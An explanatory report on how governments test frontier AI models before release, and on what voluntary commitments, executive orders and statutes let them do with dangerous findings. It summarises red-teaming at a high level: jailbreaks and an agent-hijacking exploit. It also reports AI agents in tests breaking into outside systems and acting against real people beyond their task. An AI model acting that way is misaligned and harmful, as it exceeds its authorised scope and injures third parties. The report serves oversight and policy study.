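# Government testing of frontier AI models: legal powers, voluntary commitments, and who acts on a dangerous finding

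## How governments test AI models before release

Pre-release evaluation tests a new AI model for abilities that could do serious harm, and for weaknesses in the measures that contain them, before customers or the public can use it. The developer, the company that trains the model and decides whether to release it, does most of this testing. Since late 2023, some governments have also run their own testing institutes. The best known are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and both get access to unreleased models because developers agree to provide it. Few laws compel a developer to submit a model. A government may therefore learn that a model is dangerous and have no obvious way to act on the finding.

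### What the institutes look at

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Because that standard changes as models improve, laws that need a fixed threshold usually base it on training compute (the amount of calculation used to train the model), the developer's revenue, or both. Testers have also used compute, because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024), the AI Security Institute treated it as a rough guide to which systems deserved attention, but acknowledged that it could miss risky ones.

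A developer's options after release depend on how people access the model. Many frontier models run only on servers that the developer controls, so the developer can monitor use, ban accounts, quickly add filters or shut the model down. Other developers publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, for anyone to download. The download does not include the filters on the developer's servers, users can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and nobody can reliably withdraw it. A dangerous finding made after the weights are published therefore comes too late to change much. This matters because open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap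 had been six to ten months.

Testers assess what a model can do separately from what it will do for a member of the public. A model that can write working attack code has a dangerous capability even if it refuses every request for it. Refusal is a safeguard, as are filters, monitoring and limits on access. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI described training the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably, using monitoring that can stop activity that looks unauthorised, and initially limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers.

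A jailbreak is a way around a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, while a narrow one works on only a few. By December 2025, AISI had found some way to bypass the safeguards of every system it had tested, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025). But the time its staff needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. So knowing that somebody has broken a model's safeguards is of little use without also knowing how much skill and time it took, and what the model could do without them.

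### The course of one evaluation

The fullest public account of an evaluation is OpenAI's own *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which is flattering but specific. It covers AISI's work on the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, and GPT-5, released that August.

Testing began in May. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguard systems, its internal policy on biological misuse, and "helpful-only" versions of its models, which lack some of the usual guardrails. It also let the testers read the step-by-step reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for danger, and it switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. This access let the testers examine abilities that refusals would otherwise hide, and work without being slowed by repeated bans. CAISI reported in May 2026 that developers frequently supply it with models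 whose safeguards they have reduced or removed. Testing can also begin before a model is finished, and Anthropic has given both institutes access at various stages of development. However, The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI's researchers do not learn how developers train their leading models.

The institute then chooses among several ways to test the model. In automated tests, the cheapest method, software asks the model a large set of questions and a second model grades the answers, using marking schemes written by human experts. In agent tests, the model gets tools and a task with many steps, often breaking into a practice computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In expert red teaming, specialists spend time trying to get harmful help from the model. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only, say, an internet search. They give the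 most direct evidence of marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do, but they are slow and costly. AISI's 2024 plan addressed this by testing in tiers. Automated tests would take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A worrying result would lead to one to two weeks of closer manual work, and a serious one to full expert red teaming lasting several weeks. AISI called this a pilot and an ideal, and warned against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone.

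The New York Times watched four AISI experts red-team a chatbot. They first asked it for the ingredients of anthrax, and it declined. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a list of materials and equipment and a recipe.

In the OpenAI case, AISI's testers looked for universal jailbreaks both by hand and with automated attacks. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports and met with the company about once a week. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, or sometimes retrained the classifiers, the programs that flag harmful content. AISI then attacked again. According to OpenAI, AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end, since a universal attack now required sophisticated techniques and triggered so many warnings that a real attacker would probably lose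 the account before succeeding. AISI confirmed in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* (2025) that it had deep access, including to non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

Government testers find some flaws only after a model is released. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but did its red teaming on the released product, where it found two security flaws. Its staff first thought attackers couldn't use the flaws, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

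The developer makes the final decision on whether to release a model. AISI does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* (2026) notes, and the institute argued in 2024 that the science was too young to certify a model as safe. Sometimes AISI cannot confirm that a developer's fix worked. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, it took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that succeeded on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version kept AISI from checking the final set, The Decoder reported.

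Testing can itself be dangerous. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people outside their task. The agents had been given internet access to mirror a real attacker's tools. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened the controls on internet access, begun to monitor runs as they happened and redesigned some evaluations, and it could resume most of the work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

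### The testing bodies

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced Britain's AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at a summit at Bletchley Park, after the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had told him how fast the technology was moving. It was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with over 100 technical staff and no regulatory power.

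Published figures for its funding look inconsistent, mainly because some are totals and others are yearly. The New York Times reported £360 million in government backing without stating a period. Mint's *AI oversight* (2026), an opinion column, reported £240 million granted in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. The annual budget is the right figure for comparing it with other bodies. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) records that the Chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million in October 2026.

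CAISI also began in 2023 as an AI Safety Institute, under President Biden. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025, then renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, using the president's preferred term for AI. Most of its work to date carries the name CAISI. As of May 2026, it had agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, but Congress had passed no law to give it permanent standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (2026).

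By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. The total may also include tests done after release, since the agreements cover those too. CAISI's mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is broader than testing. It includes voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, studies of foreign models, and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

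The US centre runs on $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). One director lasted four days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, and former officials told AP that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that politics or the industry will now influence the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which view is right because the centre's reports are no longer public.

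The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, which set it up in 2024. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, many of whom work on policy and research funding rather than testing. Its authority comes from the EU's AI Act, a law that lets the Commission demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. The EU, Britain and the United States belong to a ten-member network of testing bodies, which published its first guidance on good evaluation practice in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

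### Access, finding, decision, enforcement

Government testing leads to action in four steps. The government first needs access to the model in a form worth testing. Testing must then produce a finding, which is a result that shows a danger. Somebody must decide whether to release the model, delay it, add safeguards, or admit only vetted users. The last step is enforcement, which makes the developer follow that decision even if it disagrees.

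A body can manage one of these and be unable to do the next. AISI had access to GPT-5.5 and made a finding, but the decision was OpenAI's. In September 2026 AISI lacked access to another model, though its staff were as able as they had been the month before. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release but had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

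What happens between a finding and a decision is harder to see from outside. For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), published by Harvard's Belfer Center, Stephen Casper and three colleagues reviewed 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, universities and independent testers. Of 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 had no specific company response on the public record. Companies may fix problems without announcing it, so the figure is better evidence of what outsiders can check than of what developers do. Of the 211 safety-related findings that the team could trace, only one led to binding government action, which is harder to hide than a company's fixes.

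Whether a government can enforce a step against an unwilling developer depends on whether the step rests on a voluntary commitment or a statutory power. A voluntary commitment is a developer's promise to test, share or withhold a model, and no court or regulator can enforce the promise itself. A statutory power is a named public body's legal authority to require or forbid something, with a penalty for refusal. Each of the four steps can rest on either, so one country may use both. A government may get access by agreement and still act under a law written for another purpose, as the United States did in June 2026 when it used export controls against two Anthropic models. A law may also require a test but let the developer choose the tester.

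Companies can face government pressure even when testing is voluntary. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. By May Anthropic had renegotiated its testing agreement with CAISI, another arm of the same government. Nothing on record connects the two events, but a company negotiates differently with a government that has already acted against it. Commitments to different governments can also conflict. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* (The Indian Express, 2026) cites reports from September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until an American review was over. In October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, under its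 voluntary agreements. Narayan added that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how permanent any such arrangement is.

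## What voluntary commitments promise and what happens when they are broken

Developers have made four kinds of promise about testing. They write their own safety policies, sign public pledges, make agreements with testing institutes, and join government frameworks. In practice, these differ in who would notice a breach, which matters because a breach that nobody notices has no consequences for the company.

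| Kind of promise | What the company promises | To whom | Who can check | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own safety policy | To test for certain dangers and add safeguards if it finds them | The public, in general terms | Company staff; outsiders only through what the company publishes | Bad publicity, or a revised policy |
| Public pledge | General good practice, such as outside testing or audits | Governments and the public | Journalists, researchers, and an auditor if the pledge provides for one | Criticism, and possibly legal action for deception |
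| Signed agreement with an institute | Access to models before and after release | The institute | The institute, as far as its access goes | No announced penalty |
| Government framework | To submit certain models for a limited time | The government | Officials; outsiders only if the text is public | No penalty under the framework, though officials may turn to other powers |

A company's own safety policy can become legally binding. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to follow the safety policies they publish. Where no such law applies, a company can simply change its policy. When OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, it reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

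### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. One was to have both staff and outsiders test models before release. Nine more companies joined later. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, governments and leading developers agreed that governments should take part in such testing. Sixteen companies made more demanding commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They promised to publish safety policies stating what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level.

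Only the Seoul pledge covered whether to release a model. But each company chose its own threshold and judged for itself whether a model had crossed it, so a company could keep the pledge by setting the threshold high.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and three colleagues used a detailed scoring scheme to grade 16 companies' public disclosures against the eight White House commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Because the scores measure disclosure, a company with excellent security that publishes nothing about it gets the same zero as a company with poor security. This limits what the study can show about conduct, but it also exposes a weakness in the pledge, which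 left outsiders unable to tell the two companies apart.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro is a well-documented case of an alleged breach. The company made the model available in March 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanies a release, and published a short first report about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told Time magazine that it was honouring them and that outside bodies, including AISI, had tested the model. It also confirmed that AISI had received the model only after the March release. Google had earlier described the March version as experimental and said that a report would come with the full release. So the accusation depends partly on whether an experimental version that the public can use counts as released. The Seoul text gave nobody the authority to settle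 that, and Google faced no penalty.

### The agreements with CAISI

An institute that has signed an agreement with a developer can at least tell whether it has received the model. On 5 May 2026 NIST announced agreements between CAISI and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, these built on earlier partnerships, and the parties had renegotiated the terms to fit directives from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and the White House's AI Action Plan. The agreements allow government evaluators to test models before and after public release, and to work in classified environments, where tests can draw on secret information. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security.

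All the terms that NIST announced concern access and research. The announcement, as Edwards relayed it, did not require developers to delay a release until CAISI has finished testing or to fix what CAISI finds. Under those terms, a developer could honour its agreement and still release a model that CAISI considered dangerous. The public might not hear of the disagreement, since CAISI had stopped publishing its research by November.

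The renegotiation also shows that such an agreement is only as stable as the administration's policy. A new commerce secretary or action plan can change what the testers look for.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which ordered a broader framework and allows the government up to 30 days with a model. A draft that Politico published on 22 May would have given it 90 days. Trump had been due to sign that version in late May but delayed after objections from industry, including from his former AI adviser David Sacks, according to the trade news site PPC Land.

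The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to produce two things, in consultation with other officials. One was a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify, after consulting others. The second was a voluntary framework with three parts:

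- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would qualify.
- It can give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days.
- It can work with the government to choose "trusted partners", organisations that get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order's wording is narrower than many summaries of it. The 30 days fall before the developer's planned release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public gets the model. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered the government five days would still be within the order's terms. The order therefore does not impose a standstill, a fixed period in which a developer may not release a model while an authority examines it. The threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but gave serious help with biological weapons would not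 reach it.

Under clause 3(c), the section cannot be read as authorising any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. The NSA director's designation therefore does not directly affect whether the developer may go ahead. But the clause restricts only what officials can do under that section, so it is not a general assurance that the government will not interfere with releases. Section 5 preserves any authority Congress has given agencies in other laws, and later in June the Commerce Department used its export control powers against two Anthropic models.

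Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all called the order an important step. The law firm Ropes & Gray was warier. It pointed out that the criteria are classified, so developers may not know in advance whether a model qualifies, and the public cannot comment on the criteria as it usually can on a federal standard. It added that foreign developers may find it hard to hand a model to an American intelligence agency because their own governments could object.

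### The framework of August 2026

Officials finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August, a White House official told Semafor. The White House announced this on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day, the White House briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others. Several of these companies had not seen the details before the meeting, people familiar with the plans told Semafor (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). The text may not have been final, since participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai).

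The White House had no plans to publish the framework, so its contents are known only from people who heard them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk, though one person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers may hand over such a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close as possible to the version they intend to launch. Various administration officials will run the review, with no single agency in charge.

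During the review, the model will reportedly be kept in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's own employees will face limits on using it. This goes beyond the June order. If this is accurate, the framework covers a developer's internal use of a model before release, which earlier governance proposals often left out. It would also make participation more burdensome, because developers use their newest models in their own research.

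The White House vetting plan exempts open-weight models, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported the day after the briefing in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. AFP's account in The Standard, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, attributed the exemption to a wish to stay competitive with China. The exemption covers the models for which testing before release matters most, and it also covers the Chinese models that worry Washington. Yet some open-weight developers dislike it. They told Nolan that customers may come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

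The White House had still not released the text of its testing framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and no text appears to have come out since. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from left and right had asked for it before that date. People who otherwise disagree have objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook cannot protect the public if only the companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who is sceptical of regulation, accused the administration of devising what amounts to a licensing regime in secret.

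Officials may have good reason to keep the benchmarks secret, since attackers could learn from a published test of hacking ability what a model can do, and developers could train for it. The reason for keeping the framework's procedures secret is less clear. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept to the framework unless they know how long a review lasts, which agency leads it and what the company must do after a bad result.

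### The September accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page document at the White House. Accounts call it either the White House Accord on Super Intelligence or the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which are its title and subtitle (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). The signatories were Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, and Elon Musk, whose company appears in different accounts as xAI, SpaceXAI or SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

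They signed after an uncomfortable summer. By early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed that a model had broken into another organisation's systems during safety testing. The accord answers this with what its signatories call four layers of controls and audits. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company undertakes to:

1. run internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep them from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
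2. empower an internal team to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
3. bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same thing;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the reports.

The accord does not commit companies to give a government access to a model, wait for a test result, or hold back a dangerous model. The auditor checks whether a company's controls operate as the company intended, not whether the model is safe to release, so a company with modest controls that work as designed could pass. The accord also does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted. Two companies could therefore receive clean reports for quite different things.

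The White House announced no means of enforcement. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Zuckerberg described the accord as a start. The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law, and that every company training frontier models should adopt them.

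The White House published a timetable for the commitments later, on the evening of 3 December, after members of the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies. By 31 December 2026, each company is to have formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House said the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by the same day to review compliance, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

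Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the timetable sets no date for the auditors to finish their work. Outsiders can easily verify that a company has hired an auditor, and the companies will probably all do so on time. The harder questions are how much the auditor gets to see and whether anyone outside the company reads the report, and the companies have set no date for either. As of early December 2026, none of the deadlines has passed, so there is no record of compliance to judge.

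### What gives a pledge force

Reputation is the most obvious pressure and perhaps the weakest. It works only when outsiders can see a breach, and even then the company can dispute what it promised, as with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Financial and legal pressures are stronger.

A public promise can make a company liable for deception. If the company tells customers that an independent auditor checks its safeguards and no auditor does, a regulator or a customer can sue over the false statement without having to show that the promise was binding. Arnold & Porter lists this risk for the accord's signatories, and adds that the Securities and Exchange Commission could act if a listed company's departure from its commitment amounts to a material misrepresentation. A specific claim, such as having hired an auditor by 31 December, is much easier to disprove than a claim to have "robust" controls.

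The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is the regulator best placed to bring such a case. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, and the investigation should compel executives to testify and hand over documents. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies. The force was due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation in October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA and left out the FTC.

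Courts can also use a voluntary standard to decide what counts as reasonable care. If most large developers hire outside auditors, a developer that did not would find it harder to defend itself against a negligence claim, even if it had never signed a commitment. Insurers may consider whether a developer hires outside auditors too. OpenAI already faces a class action over a July 2026 incident in which its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus that it could face "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

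Government contracts can turn a pledge into an obligation. An agency that writes the accord's four layers into its purchasing terms can enforce them like any other term, and the supplier may have to pass them on to its own suppliers. But officials decide what to ask for, and they don't always ask for more safety. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon asked for looser limits.

The strongest pressure on companies has probably been fear of what the government might do otherwise. Ropes & Gray expected the June order to become a standard that companies feel obliged to meet, because any company that stays out while its rivals take part invites suspicion. In late June, one outlet reported that OpenAI had limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a few trusted partners at the government's request, with officials approving access case by case. This was a conditional release, meaning one allowed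 only on stated terms. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the same outlet that the arrangement was "soft compliance". She argued that a company has no real room to refuse once the White House believes its model threatens national security.

A voluntary system can evidently restrain a developer quite firmly, but it has no rule for when to do so. Five Democratic senators complained before the August briefing that companies were getting changing, ad hoc instructions from the White House instead of clear, public standards. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, said of the framework that the country still has no predictable process in law for evaluating the security of frontier models. When pressure depends on officials' judgement, they can also drop it if they change their minds, and no outsider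 can demand that they apply it.

### The antitrust suit over a joint slowdown

A developer that holds back a dangerous model may lose customers to a rival that releases one. The natural remedy is for several developers to promise restraint together, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit what they sell, and a joint promise to delay releases could look like such an agreement.

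On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on that theory, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They allege that the companies' leaders entered an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slower pace of AI development. Public statements in favour of the same policy are not in themselves an agreement, and companies are generally free to ask the government for regulation, so the plaintiffs will have to show more. Still, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to be cautious about any shared commitment on timing. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering talks about safety, whereas OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work need not wait for one.

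The September accord, signed 11 days after the suit, contains nothing about pace. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards and best practices. Industries commonly do this, and it is much easier to defend than an agreed delay. Trump's signature does not exempt those meetings from antitrust law. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, consulted antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* in November 2026. Most of them opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed the idea of guidance from regulators on what competitors may discuss.

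## Testing without a legal right of access in the United Kingdom

A legal right of access is a statutory power to obtain a model for testing. A law that creates one has to specify which body can demand a model and which models it can demand. It also has to set the form of the model, the deadline and the penalty for not providing it. Otherwise, a developer could comply but make the test nearly useless by handing over only the public version, which still refuses some requests, or by waiting until after release, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

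AISI has no legal right of access to models. In 2024, the Commons science committee raised concerns about reports that the institute could not get some models before release, despite what developers had agreed at Bletchley Park, according to Computer Weekly. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had tested more than 30 models (Parallel Parliament, 2026), but three months later it did not test an important one.

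### The access dispute of 2026

The companies and the two governments have said little publicly about the dispute, so parts of the story rely on unnamed sources in press reports.

| Date | On the record | Press reports without a named source |
|---|---|---|
| April to June | AISI had Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release | None needed |
| 1 September | Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for US organisations only; AISI did not have it | British officials feared a protectionist turn among US companies |
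| Late September | Britain said it was still working closely with the US and the developers | The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until a US review |
| 12 October | AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | The White House had changed its mind after British lobbying |

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong cyber abilities, and gave it only to selected partners. According to News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing, and it published findings six days after the announcement. On 16 June a minister told the Lords that AISI had also been among a handful of organisations with early access to Fable, the counterpart Anthropic built for general release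 (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Lord Young of Acton, a Conservative peer who opposes new AI regulation, argued in the debate on 4 June that Anthropic's decision to bring Mythos to AISI showed that companies have a commercial incentive to put safety first. There was some evidence for this. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's published reports on their newest models listed several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found, so a developer that shut AISI out would be giving up useful work.

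A developer's home government can also restrict who gets a model. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, wherever they were. It lifted the order on 1 July, on terms that confined Mythos 5 to approved US organisations and had Anthropic coordinate with the government on future models, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. A week later Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons Business and Trade Committee, said at a hearing that the United States had delayed Britain's access to some advanced models in recent weeks. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, did not dispute this, according to the transcript in the committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

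Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. This was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Financial Times, which broke the story, reported that Anthropic had declined to submit the model, but this may not have been the company's free choice. In its launch announcement, quoted in Greek in enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, Anthropic said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible. This would fit the July terms, though neither Anthropic nor the US government has publicly said that those terms kept the model from AISI.

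Byrne's committee was meanwhile struggling to get a meeting with AISI, which it had requested in July. On 7 September Byrne complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that AISI had taken almost two months to respond and had then offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). In a letter to Byrne that month, de Zoete acknowledged that AISI had not had access to Mythos 5.1, but wrote that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had it, and that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes another line, in which de Zoete said that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test a range of models that represent jumps in capability across the industry. That is probably true, and it is useful for tracking the technology,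 but it doesn't help much if the dangerous model is the one AISI can't test.

On 22 September OpenAI and Anthropic launched several more models. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. It cited a person with knowledge of the matter and a senior US official. The official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official, also unnamed, confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Neither company confirmed it.

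The claim about every new model is hard to reconcile with AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, unless American testers had already finished with that model. The request appeared to be only for a delay, but if a company releases the model before the delay ends, AISI loses the chance to test it before release and to get its safeguards fixed before anyone can attack them.

The White House restored access in October after lobbying by Narayan, the Telegraph reported, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. In a speech on 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. The only model Narayan named was Google's, although the reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Ministers had never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, as The Indian Express pointed out, so it would have been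 awkward for them to announce that it had been restored. Narayan came closest by crediting "the conversations we've had" for Britain's ability to test the new models, but did not say whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1.

### What a British statute would have changed

If Parliament had passed a law in 2025 barring companies from selling a frontier model in Britain until AISI had tested it, the law would have made little difference in April, when AISI got Mythos anyway. It would have made no difference on 1 September, because Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to anyone in Britain.

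A statutory right of access could have made a difference in late September. The White House reportedly made a request that companies could refuse without legal penalty. They had to choose between shutting out AISI and annoying the Trump administration, and British law gave them no reason to keep AISI involved. If a statute had required companies to let AISI test new models before selling them in Britain, a company would have had a reason to refuse the White House, or at least to press for a quick American review. It might instead have launched a few weeks late in Britain, making customers there wait, but AISI would have got its test either way.

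RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes the June directive, a binding American order, as covering "any foreign national", which would include AISI's British staff. Anthropic could not have obeyed both that order and a British demand for the model. It could have avoided a British penalty by not selling the model in Britain, but no British law could have made handing it over lawful in the United States.

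The underlying limit is enforcement. Parliament can pass a law about what a company does in California, but British officials can't search its offices there, and they can't easily collect a fine from a company with no assets or customers in Britain. In November, the Commons committee, now called the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that most developers of the most advanced models are based in the United States and China and so are beyond Britain's jurisdiction. That is a little too pessimistic about companies that sell in Britain or employ people there, such as Google DeepMind, which has an American parent company but its head office in London. A British law can reach such companies through their local sales and staff, but how far it can make them hand over a model depends on how much they would lose by leaving.

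It is uncertain how much developers would lose if Britain blocked a sale. A developer that earns most of its money elsewhere could decide to skip Britain for a while, leaving British companies without a model that their foreign competitors, and perhaps foreign attackers, were using. The threat to block a sale is therefore most credible for a model so dangerous that Britain would rather not have it, and least credible for one that British cyber defenders badly want.

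A sales condition would also do little about open-weight models, and the committee expects cheap Chinese ones to spread widely. AISI can download and test such a model without permission, but only once everyone else can download it too. A Chinese developer that gives its model away may have no British sales to lose, and British users could still download it from abroad.

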